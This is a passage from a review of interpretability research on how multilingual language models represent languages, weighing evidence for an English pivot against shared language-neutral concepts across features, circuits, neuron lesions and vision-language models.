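The middle features are multilingual, but Haiku doesn't produce words in every language the same way. The features for saying "large" often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on extra features, such as one for saying "large" in Chinese.

English quotation marks also promote the English word "large" indirectly. Their direct effect on it is weak and mixed, but they suppress other features that would make it less likely. One of these features promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages such as French and makes it less likely in other languages, especially English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is its default output.

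Defaulting to English is different from using English as a pivot. Toy system C could answer in English unless a language label selected another dictionary, without its concept codes becoming any more English. But Haiku's default also resembles toy system B, where only French and Chinese words need a dictionary. Haiku falls somewhere between the two, since its English answers need less conversion than its French or Chinese ones but still involve features of their own.

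This arrangement might also explain why Wendler and colleagues found English words in Llama-2 with the logit lens, even if the model doesn't translate into English. The lens skips the later layers, where extra features could steer the answer towards Chinese, and shows only a feature's direct effect on the output. The two models may work differently, but if Llama-2 has features like Haiku's, the lens would show "large" even when the feature behind it is equally active in every language.

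### Training models without English

In a finished model trained largely on English, any code shared by all the languages is also used for English, so it is hard to tell whether the code is English or was only learned from English. Changing the training data partly solves this problem, because a model that has hardly seen English can't translate everything into English.

Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training data, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so at 90% English each had only 2.5%. They used a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of all five languages. They trained another model without English, on equal parts of the other four languages.

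To measure sharing, they looked at how each transcoder feature's activity was spread over languages. If $p_l$ is the share of its active sequences that are in language $l$, its multilingual score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

The score is 1 for a feature equally active in all five languages, 0.43 for one equally active in only two, and 0 for one active in a single language. In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

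Shared middle layers therefore don't require an English pivot. This result is stronger evidence than another measurement on Llama-2 would be, because the experiment removes English from the training data instead of trying to identify it among the hidden states. Web pages in French or German probably brought in a little English, but the model is unlikely to have learned from so little text to route everything through English.

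The result doesn't show that models trained mostly on English lack a pivot, since an English code used for every language would also score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a "pivot language", but they don't mean a particular language.

The four languages had equal shares, so neither French nor Chinese was an obvious candidate to take English's place, but the multilingual score couldn't have detected a pivot if one had formed. A balanced mixture also doesn't show what happens when another language dominates. It would be useful to compare a model trained on 90% Chinese with one trained on 90% English by having both translate "elder brother" and "younger brother" from Hungarian into Japanese. If only the English-dominated model tended to confuse the two, its internal code would seem to reflect the less specific English word "brother". If neither did, a simple pivot through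 the dominant language would be less plausible.

Harrasse and colleagues describe the shared space as a property of the architecture, which goes further than their evidence. They varied the data much more than the architecture, and the rise and fall did not appear in their four-layer models.

There are also differences between languages that the similar curves don't show. When asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English failed. Its graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in the Arabic graph for the 50% mixture. Adding this group to the failing model, at a strength found by searching, restored the right answer. A model can therefore have a shared mechanism that some languages are unable to activate.

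The models did better in English even with equal amounts of text in each language, so an accuracy gap does not necessarily mean that one language had more training data. Harrasse and colleagues partly blame the tokeniser, which split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. The Arabic fragments often carried no meaning, so the early layers first had to reassemble the words.

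Another of their findings is difficult to use. They report that 77% of the features specific to other languages were also specific to English in the 20% mixture, and 84% in the 90% mixture, and infer that the languages converge on English. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of its active sequences are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its active sequences were split equally between them, so the definition can't produce overlaps this large.

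### Grammar that English mostly lacks

Grammar provides a better chance to find distinctions that English words don't make. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features of number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, across 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down a hidden state instead of imitating an MLP:

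$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the features fail to reproduce.

For each language, researchers trained probes to recognise grammatical properties from the middle layer and found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

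English shows gender in words such as "he" and "she" but not in most nouns, whereas French and German assign a gender to every noun, often a different one for nouns with the same meaning. A gender feature shared this widely is hard to reconcile with a pivot that keeps only what English words express. A pivot that carried grammatical labels alongside its English codes could fit the finding, but it would be doing more than translating into English. Brinkmann and colleagues take their results as support for Wendler and colleagues' proposal that the models' common language is concepts.

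Removing every feature that influenced the probes in at least two languages cut their accuracy in Llama to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features cut it to 64%. These results show what the probes depend on, but the model itself might not use the same information.

Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. For some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough, and some features that strongly affected a probe seemed to have little effect on what the model wrote. The successful changes are good evidence that the models use some grammatical features across languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues similarly found circuits shared between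 English and Chinese.

### When a recurring feature does nothing obvious

A feature can be active and still have little effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that make Google's Gemma models start translating. The search covered four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese, including one without English. In both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, 22 features passed the tests in all four settings.

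They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features improved translation in every setting when doubled and harmed it in every setting when set to zero. Across 23 combinations of languages, doubling it raised scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 1.00 to 7.46 points. In Gemma 3, one feature had similar effects in all but one of the 23 combinations.

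These two features seem to control whether the model translates, not how it represents the meaning. When Gemma 2 translated from English into Chinese, 35.6% of its answers weren't usable translations, for instance because they were in the wrong language. Doubling the feature reduced this share to 21.9%, and removing the feature increased it to 52.9%. A model could share features like these across languages under any internal organisation that connects the languages.

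Nguyen and colleagues found small or inconsistent effects for nearly all the other features, but their figures for Gemma 3 are less clear-cut. Six of the other 21 features also improved translation in all four original settings when doubled and harmed it when removed, though their effects were smaller. Removing another feature lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the chosen one, but doubling it also lowered the score. The model may need that feature at its normal strength, in which case the feature does shared work without being a switch. The researchers also tested features one at a time, so they could have missed several that do the same job and can compensate when one is removed.

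A stricter test is to replace a feature's value in one language with its value in another. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) did this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using school mathematics problems that models had solved correctly in six languages. They found the features that were active for the same problem in two languages, such as French and Russian, then put the French values into the Russian run and measured how much the next-token prediction changed.

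They did this with two kinds of sparse autoencoder. One simply learned to reproduce the hidden states. The other also learned to give similar features to different versions of the same problem. The second made the languages look more alike at nearly every layer, but it often failed to make the swaps less disruptive:

| Model | Active features shared, first autoencoder | Layers where the second made swaps less disruptive |
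|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

Disruption here means the change in the prediction per swapped feature, minus the change from swaps within one language. Geometric similarity rose most in Llama, but swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers. Measuring geometric similarity therefore can't replace testing whether features are interchangeable.

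Gemma's results also show that a high rate of sharing may mean little. With the first autoencoder, swapping the shared values still changed the most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer. In a control at one layer, values from an unrelated problem were no more disruptive than values from the same problem in another language. Bogdanov and Huang explain that Gemma shares about 90% of its features whatever the problem. Many of those features could represent something common to all the solutions, such as that a final answer is near, rather than reasoning about a particular problem.

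The 4–6% overlap in Llama doesn't prove that the model uses separate circuits either. Its autoencoders had only 60 problems, split between training and testing, and may have created separate French and Russian features for something the model represents once. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens and found far more overlap in a larger Llama model, though they counted only the features most relevant to grammar. The measured overlap between two languages depends on which features researchers extract as well as on the model.

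## Overlapping circuits and selective damage

Besides counting shared features, researchers can compare the circuits a model uses for two languages, or damage part of the model and see which languages it handles worse. Without further tests, similar circuits for English and Chinese do not establish that the two languages share components, and damage that affects only Chinese does not establish that Chinese has components of its own.

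### One method in two separate models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, gave models sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had worked out how the English model GPT-2 does this with its attention heads:

1. Some heads detect that "Susan" appears twice.
2. Others stop the model from attending to "Susan".
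3. A last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that matter. Path patching is a form of activation patching that replaces one head's output at a time with its output from an altered version of the sentence. They also used a method that estimates how much each head contributes to the hidden states without using an altered sentence.

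In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, mostly the same attention heads mattered in English and Chinese, and they had the same roles. Across 50 examples in each language, how often each head was highly active in English had a correlation of 0.72 with how often it was highly active in Chinese. The correlation between the English name task and an unrelated English task was 0.48, so some of the overlap probably comes from heads that are useful for almost any task.

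The researchers then compared two monolingual models, GPT-2 and the Chinese model CPM, which have the same architecture and size but were trained on entirely different text. Both developed nearly the same circuit. The main difference was that GPT-2 had some heads that worked against the copied name, while CPM had one that suppressed the repeated name.

GPT-2 and CPM have no parts in common, so finding the same steps in two languages doesn't show that the languages share anything. A network could learn the same method separately for each language. In toy system A, for example, the three tables work in exactly the same way but share no entries.

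The BLOOM result is stronger because it shows overlap in the heads themselves, not just in the steps. GPT-2's main name-copying heads are in layers 9 and 10, and CPM's are in layers 8, 9 and 11. If BLOOM had learned its English and Chinese circuits independently, we would expect them to use different heads too. BLOOM-560M has 384 heads, so two randomly chosen sets of 20 would share about one on average. The positions of heads in real circuits are more constrained, because the model has to detect the repeated name before it can copy the other one, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overlap.

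A shared head can still process each language separately, because its output is a vector that could carry English information in one direction and Chinese information in another. The task also can't show whether the model uses a pivot language or language-neutral concepts, because a model can copy a name without translating it into anything.

### A step that only English needs

Zhang and colleagues' second task shows how damage can affect one language when most of the circuit is shared. In English, the model has to complete "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked". Chinese verbs don't change with tense, so in Chinese the model only has to repeat the verb.

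In Qwen2-0.5B, three heads that copy the verb were important in both languages. Silencing these heads lowered the correct verb's rank among possible next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Two other heads, which promote past-tense forms, were often active in English but not in Chinese.

They then silenced the MLPs in the last four layers. In English, the model had preferred the past tense to the present in 97% of cases, and this fell to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the right verb was the model's first choice about 25% of the time before and 24% after.

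English uses the same copying heads as Chinese and adds a step that Chinese doesn't need, though from that last result alone we might conclude that English has its own circuit.

### Using a direction from one language in another

A better test of sharing is to find something in one language and use it to control the model in another. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for grammar. Take the English phrases "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which should lead to "is" and "are". Let $b$ be a hidden state from the first and $s$ the corresponding one from the second. The researchers train a direction $a$, of length 1, so that swapping only the part of the hidden state along that direction changes "is" to "are":

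$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

They then keep $a$ fixed and apply the same formula to a pair of Italian phrases to see whether "è" (is) changes to "sono" (are). If Italian had its own mechanism, with its own direction for number, the English direction should have almost no effect. This is because two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which the smallest Llama model in the study uses, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

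The study covered 15 languages, four models and three constructions, though not every language has every construction. The constructions were subject-verb agreement, the choice of "he" or "she" to match an earlier name, and the difference between "I know that she saw the…" and "I know what she saw". One of the two main controls applied the direction to ungrammatical answers, such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied it to a different construction. For every model and construction, directions transferred between languages significantly better than either control.

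The direction might link "is" to "è" without representing number in general, so Boguraev and colleagues tested directions trained on "is" and "are" with other verbs, such as "has" and "have". For subject–verb agreement, transfer was still clearly stronger than in both controls. For sentences like "I know what she saw", transfer usually wasn't significantly better than with ungrammatical answers, so the evidence for an abstract mechanism is weaker there. The pronoun task had no suitable alternative words to test.

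Grammatical similarity was the best predictor of transfer. When the grammatical distance between two languages increased by one standard deviation, the transfer score fell by between 0.32 and 1.04, depending on the construction and the position in the sentence. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Transfer was significantly better within families only in some models and positions for the two kinds of agreement, and never for the construction in "I know what she saw". Larger models did not transfer significantly more or less than smaller ones.

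Languages with similar grammar also tend to share tokens and related words, so the effect of grammatical similarity is hard to isolate. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

All three constructions exist in English, so an English pivot could also produce the transfer. The pattern across languages offers a little evidence against such a pivot. In mGPT, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to directions from other languages. Being one of these "hubs" correlated with having grammar typical of the group (0.59 to 0.85) and, less consistently, with having more training text (0.20 to 0.72). If everything went through the language with the most text, we would expect the amount of text to matter more. But these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

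The test also does not move a signal between languages, since both $b$ and $s$ in the Italian test come from Italian phrases. Success shows that Italian and English represent number along a similar direction, but it does not show that a value from an English sentence would work inside an Italian one.

### Agreement in 29 languages

The evidence in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* is broader but less direct. The researchers gave six models from five families prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" in 29 languages. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the "he" prompt into the "I" prompt and measured how far this restored the ending for "he". They scored every head this way in every language, then checked whether the same heads scored highly in different languages.

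Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation between two languages' scores was 0.59. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs had much less in common. The correlation also varied with the change of subject:

| Change of subject | Does the English verb change? | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I / you | No | 0.63–0.69 |
| I / he | Yes | 0.60–0.64 |
| he / they | Yes | 0.54–0.56 |
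| we / they | No | 0.50–0.52 |

How much the other languages share doesn't seem to depend on whether English marks a distinction on its verbs. The highest correlations are for "I" and "you", which take the same form of every English verb except "be". This counts against a pivot that carries only what English verbs express, though a pivot could still keep the distinction through the English pronouns.

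The best predictor of sharing was whether both languages had to change the verb. English fell between the languages that do and those that do not, such as Chinese and Swedish. In all six models, the important heads for English resembled those for the other languages more when English had to add an "-s", as in "he speaks". Similarity also tended to increase during BLOOM's training, but it didn't rise consistently with model size.

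The study also compares what the shared heads attend to, dividing each head's attention between the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The average similarity between languages was about 0.93, which the researchers take as a sign that the heads have similar functions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the attention goes to "everything else" in any language. The study describes the average profiles of languages with and without verb endings as starkly different, yet their cosine similarity is 0.985. This comparison is rough, because averages hide differences between individual heads.

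Every patch in this study stayed within one language. The results show that the same heads matter in Spanish and Italian, but a head might use a different code in each. Copying a head's output from a Spanish "he" prompt into an Italian "I" prompt would test this.

### How researchers select language-specific neurons

The opposite inference, from selective damage to separate machinery, relies mostly on "language-specific" neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a selection method that many later studies use or try to improve. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language for which its activation was above zero, divided these shares by their sum and calculated the entropy. This score, called LAPE, is calculated like Harrasse and colleagues' multilingual score, but without scaling the maximum to 1. A neuron active on 60% of French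 tokens and 5% of tokens in each of English and Chinese scores 0.51, while one equally active in all three languages scores 1.10. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language.

In the largest Llama-2 model, this gave about 23,000 neurons. Around 7,000 were in the second layer and more than 1,000 were in each of the last four, while each layer from 5 to 47 had only about 100.

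The method does not measure how strongly a neuron activates. If a neuron's activation is always above zero, but far higher in French than in other languages, its entropy is the maximum possible and the method classifies it as neutral. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of activations, including negative ones.

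In Llama-3.1-8B, this approach identified English neurons that LAPE had missed. Setting them to their average values for other languages made the model much worse at predicting English text, whereas doing the same to LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage. The selection method may therefore partly explain why some studies found few English neurons, a result that seemed to point to a pivot or an English-influenced hub.

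Whether a neuron counts as specific also depends on which languages the researchers include. In the same study, 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with at least one other language, usually Japanese. If the researchers had left out Japanese, many of these neurons would probably have looked specific to Chinese.

### What silencing them damages

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Silencing the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while silencing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The damage often spread to related languages. Silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the average French grade from 4.19 to 2.57, nearly as much as silencing the French neurons, which lowered it to 2.50.

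When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the damaged model wrote in Traditional characters mixed with English. Its answer still described an excited climber on the summit, much as the undamaged model's had. This one answer suggests that the damaged model could still interpret the question and produce a suitable response, but could no longer write it properly in Simplified Chinese.

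Multiple-choice tests require a model to understand a question but write almost nothing. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, used them to compare different ways of choosing neurons in Llama-2-7B. These are the results for neurons chosen to be specific to Vietnamese, with a different test for each language:

| Neurons silenced | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
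| Chosen by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Chosen at random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by contribution to the output | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |

The model did slightly better in Vietnamese when the neurons identified as Vietnamese using LAPE were silenced, and silencing random neurons did more harm. The neurons most selectively active in a language are therefore not necessarily the ones the model needs to understand it.

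Le and Li's own method, in the last row, traces the model's predictions back to the neurons that contributed to them. Silencing these neurons reduced performance in Vietnamese to the level of guessing (25% on these tests). But it also removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English (10.6 of 20.8 percentage points) and two-thirds in Chinese (6.5 of 9.7). Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, though with losses this large in other languages, even "selective" seems to apply only loosely.

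### Neurons for reading and writing a language

However a model organises its languages, it needs some components for reading and writing Chinese. Damaging them would affect mainly Chinese whether the model had separate circuits, a pivot language or language-neutral concepts. Similarly, deleting the French output words affected only French in all three toy systems.

Most studies find language-specific neurons in the first and last layers, where we would expect them. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that in models trained to follow instructions, they are mainly in the last layers. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined a multilingual antonym task and found language-specific neurons throughout the model, none of which controlled the output language by itself.

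Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for neurons that move hidden states between each language's own region and a region that all languages share. If $h$ is the hidden state just before an MLP, $\alpha_i v_i$ is what neuron $i$ adds to it and $C$ is the centre of the target region, the neuron's score is

$$\text{score}_i = \operatorname{mean}\big[\cos(h + \alpha_i v_i,\, C) - \cos(h,\, C)\big]$$

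A neuron with a high score moves hidden states towards the centre. The researchers looked for neurons that move hidden states into the shared region in layers 1–20 of Llama-3-8B, and for neurons that move them back out towards the output language in layers 21–32.

The second group was more language-specific. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how much a neuron's activity depended on the language, the 100 highest-scoring output neurons had values of 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.02 to 0.16 for input neurons. Tezuka and Inoue conclude that some of the language-specific neurons found in earlier studies are probably output neurons of this kind.

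They then silenced 1,000 input neurons for each language, about 0.2% of the total, and tested the model on factual questions that it had originally answered fairly well. The scores measure overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1:

| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change after silencing input neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
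| Change after silencing random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The input neurons clearly matter, but the results don't fit well with the explanation that silencing them does damage by blocking the way into the shared region. The damage was greatest in Dutch and Italian, which are the closest to English and started nearest to the shared region. Their sentences also stayed better aligned with English ones after the silencing, so this explanation predicts the least damage in these two languages. The neurons may have another function that is needed for answering questions. Testing English questions with the same neurons silenced would help to show whether they do.

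The study also can't show whether the shared region is English or language-neutral. Tezuka and Inoue assumed that it was centred on English, and calculated its centre from English sentences and their translations.

If language-specific neurons contained most of what a model can do in a language, training them should make the model better in that language. According to Tezuka and Inoue, Mondal and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that training only these neurons isn't enough to improve performance across languages. This would make sense if the neurons mainly process input and output in the language, while other parts of the model handle inference and knowledge. But the result is weak evidence for that explanation, because the attempt could also have failed if the method had selected the wrong neurons or too few of them.

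### Damaged models and brain scans

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured damage to a model by how well its hidden states predicted activity in human brains. The brain scans came from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. In six models, the researchers identified a "core" of weights that were important in all three languages and other sets that were especially important in one. They then set the top 1% of each to zero.

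Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Removing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language. Removing the English or French weights also affected predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that models have a shared backbone with some specialisation for each language.

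The effect of removing the core is less informative than its size suggests, because the damage was so severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and Qwen's vocabulary has only about 152,000 tokens, so the damaged model did much worse than random guessing. A model this damaged would probably lose its match to brain activity however it had organised its languages.

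Even a model with separate circuits could have a core in this sense, because all its circuits might depend on a basic component, such as one that keeps hidden states at a workable size, without sharing concepts or facts. Cui and colleagues ran a control in which they removed randomly chosen weights, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully rule out general damage as the explanation.

The weights for each language could mostly serve to read and write it, as in the other studies. Cui and colleagues selected these weights by their importance for predicting the next word in that language, and took the hidden states from the final layer, where the model is about to produce that word.

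### Controls for selective damage

Damage to a shared component can look selective if one language is more fragile. Suppose a model scores the right answer 3 points above the best wrong answer in English, but only 1 point above it in Swahili. If the damage reduces both margins by 2 points, the model will still answer correctly in English but not in Swahili. To check for this, researchers can compare questions on which the two languages start with equal margins, and increase the damage gradually instead of testing only one level. They can also look for a second set of neurons whose damage impairs English but spares Swahili, which Swahili's fragility alone wouldn't explain.

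The comparison with random neurons should use the same number of neurons from the same layers, ideally with similar activity. Setting neurons to a typical value is also safer than setting them to zero, which they may never normally take.

None of these controls would separate a Chinese store of knowledge from machinery for reading or writing Chinese. For that, researchers could vary the input and output languages independently. Suppose they silence a set of "Chinese" neurons in a model that could previously do all three of these tasks:

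| What the neurons do | Answer a Chinese question in French | Translate the Chinese question into French | Answer a French question in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Chinese | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Write Chinese | Works | Works | Fails |
| Store facts for Chinese questions | Fails | Works | Works |

Only the last pattern would be good evidence for separate circuits, because the model could still read and write Chinese but would no longer have the facts it needed to answer questions in Chinese. The Everest answer fits the second row best, since the model kept the content but could no longer write it in the right script.

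## Images and speech in the same network

Every experiment so far used text, which always belongs to some language, whereas a photograph belongs to none. A model that describes a photograph equally well in French and Chinese might have a separate route from the image to each language. It might instead form an English description and translate it, using English as a pivot language for images as well as text. Or it might represent images and words in a shared, language-neutral code. As with text, good descriptions in both languages wouldn't show which of these the model does.

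A model that takes images also has more parts in which languages could separate or meet. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024), in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, describe the three parts of LLaVA, a popular design:

1. An image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A connector, which is a small neural network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for tokens.
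3. A language model processes the converted patches along with the words of the question.

English could influence LLaVA through its image encoder, its connector or its language model. The encoder, CLIP, learned from images with English captions, and the language model, Vicuna, had already learned mostly from English. LLaVA's developers first trained only the connector, on 558,000 images with captions. They then trained the connector and the language model together on another 665,000 examples, more than 99% of which were in English.

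However, the encoder and connector process only the picture, so their output is the same whether the question is in French or Chinese. Any separate routes to each language could therefore diverge only inside the language model.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models bring different kinds of input, including text, code, pictures and sounds, into one shared space in their middle layers. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines information from vision, hearing and the other senses. Wu and colleagues expect inputs with similar meanings to lie close together in this space, and the logit lens to show words of the model's dominant language there, whatever the input.

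Their first test compares similarities. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for a picture, $h(c)$ the one for its caption and $h(c')$ the one for an unrelated caption, the hypothesis predicts

$$\text{sim}(h(x), h(c)) > \text{sim}(h(x), h(c'))$$

The unrelated caption controls for the crowding of hidden states into a few directions. The second test applies the logit lens. These are the main results:

| Input | Similarity | Logit lens in the middle layers |
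|---|---|---|
| 5,260 Chinese sentences | Closer to their English translations than to unrelated sentences | Llama-3 favours English words over Chinese ones after layer 17 |
| Sums such as "5+3" | Closer to "five plus three" than to other sums in words | Number words are about as probable as digits until about layer 25 |
| Python lists | Not tested | At commas, Llama-2 favours "and" over the next item in the list |
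| 1,000 photographs | Closer to their own captions than to others | LLaVA gives the right colour word for up to about 20% of patches in plain coloured pictures |
| 1,000 sound clips | Closer to their own labels than to others | SALMONN, an audio-language model, favours words from the right label over those from another |

Baichuan-2 was trained mainly on Chinese, and the lens decoded its middle layers into Chinese more than English, even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, had similar hidden states for translations. The lens mostly decoded these states into symbols with no clear meaning, so languages can share a space that doesn't decode to any of them.

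Wu and colleagues compared the pictures only with English captions, so their similarity test can't show whether the model represents a picture as an English description or in a language-neutral code. Checking whether a photograph is just as close to its French caption, in a model that reads both languages equally well, would help to distinguish the two.

### Why a red patch can decode to "red"

The lens can show "red" when a model processes a red patch, which contains no foreign word to translate. An English reading therefore doesn't require translation from another language, and could simply reflect the output vocabulary. This could also explain why the lens showed "flower" when Llama-2 processed "fleur", although translation seemed the natural explanation.

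The reading could still reflect an English description of the picture. Training a connector to make a fixed language model write "a red car" rewards connector outputs that affect the model much as English words would. In *CLAIM*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) also found English words when they applied the lens to image patches in LLaVA-1.5, and attributed them to the English text used to connect vision with language.

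A simpler explanation is also possible, because Wu and colleagues put the question "What is the color in the image?" before the picture in their colour test. The hidden state for a red patch might therefore already combine the colour with an English request to name it.

Changing one thing at a time would separate these explanations. In their pure forms, they predict that the lens would show colour words in these languages:

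| Change | Language model's vocabulary and training | Captions | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the connector on Chinese captions | English | Chinese | English |
| Use a mainly Chinese language model | Chinese | English | English |
| Ask the question in Chinese | English | English | Chinese |

The first two comparisons would be cleanest after the first stage of training, when the language model hasn't yet changed.

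The results also can depend on the readout method. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image patches with hidden states from text in context, rather than with output vectors as the logit lens does. For a patch of a church tower, it returned phrases such as "large tower with clocks" across all layers. The logit lens often returned fragments of words, punctuation and Chinese tokens. The Chinese tokens were unrelated to the image, so they are poor evidence that the model represents churches in Chinese. But LatentLens can't identify the model's internal language either, because it can return text only in the languages that researchers have stored.

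### Replacing parts of LLaVA

Hinck and colleagues made similar changes but measured the language of the replies instead of the lens readings. LLaVA models were more likely to answer in the wrong language when a question came with a picture than when the same question came with a written description of it. In most of their tests, the share of replies in the right language was 6 to 53 percentage points lower with the picture.

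They then trained 14 combinations of parts and training text. The language model was Vicuna, the Chinese-English Yi or the German-English Leo. The encoder was CLIP or DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They also used machine translation to put the training text into Chinese and German. The estimated effects on the share of replies in the right language, when the question included a picture, were:

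| Part changed | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | +17 points | +7 points |
| Image encoder | −20 points | −11 points |
| Language of the training text | −16 points | −37 points |

Changing the language model was the only thing that helped. This is weak evidence against English captions as the main cause of English replies, because errors in the translated text may have done their own harm. Hinck and colleagues point out that DINOv2 may also have been a poor match for the language models.

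Their regression also gives every combination the same baseline for questions without a picture. If Yi answers Chinese questions in Chinese more often than Vicuna does, with or without a picture, the regression will wrongly count that general difference as a smaller effect of the picture.

They also intervened in the language model. They computed the difference between its hidden states for "Describe this image in detail." in English and in the target language, then added it to the hidden state of every generated token, about a third of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, this reduced the loss caused by adding a picture from 8.5 points to 3.0. Hinck and colleagues take this as confirmation that the language model is responsible.

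But a push towards Chinese inside the language model should produce more Chinese replies wherever the preference for English came from, so its success does not show that the preference began there. In another model, BakLLaVA, the same method turned a loss of 7.3 points into a gain of 9.8, so it did more than undo the effect of the picture.

Hinck and colleagues studied the connector through readouts and comparisons between trained models, but did not intervene on it directly. When they plotted its output, the image patches formed their own cluster, away from text in any language, so the connector probably doesn't simply turn patches into the input codes for English words. Later layers could still convert the patches into something closer to English.

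### Changing a picture with an English word

To test whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues made several interventions with English words, all in the transformer's layers, after the picture or sound had entered the model. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector pointing from "three" to "two" just before the last number. At the best strength, the Llama models wrote "4=1+2+1" or its equivalent in more than 90% of 846 sums. The final "+1" adds little to this result, because the model can calculate it from the text once it has written "4=1+2". In a similar test on Python code, vectors made from the words "start" and "end" changed up to 67% of 159 function calls as intended.

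For pictures, the researchers used Chameleon, a model trained on images and text together. Each picture contained two colours, such as red and blue. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states of the red patches with the output vector for "green" minus the one for "red", then asked the model which colours were in the picture. The intervention counted as a success only if the model answered green and blue, so a general tendency to say "green" wasn't enough. At the best layer, the intervention succeeded in over 80% of 48 cases.

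Researchers tested sound by giving SALMONN recordings of animals and asking whether each animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they shifted the model's activations from the recorded animal towards another by adding the difference between the vectors for their English names. As they increased the strength of this shift, the answers moved towards the correct ones for the new animal. A push to repeat the new animal's name wouldn't explain this, because the answers were "yes" or "no".

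These results are good evidence that later layers can use English words in place of information from a picture or sound, but they don't show that the original hidden states were English. In Chameleon, the lens matched patches to the English names of the objects in them no better than to random names, except at one layer, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The colour replacement still worked, so later layers may be able to use an English vector that the patches don't normally contain.

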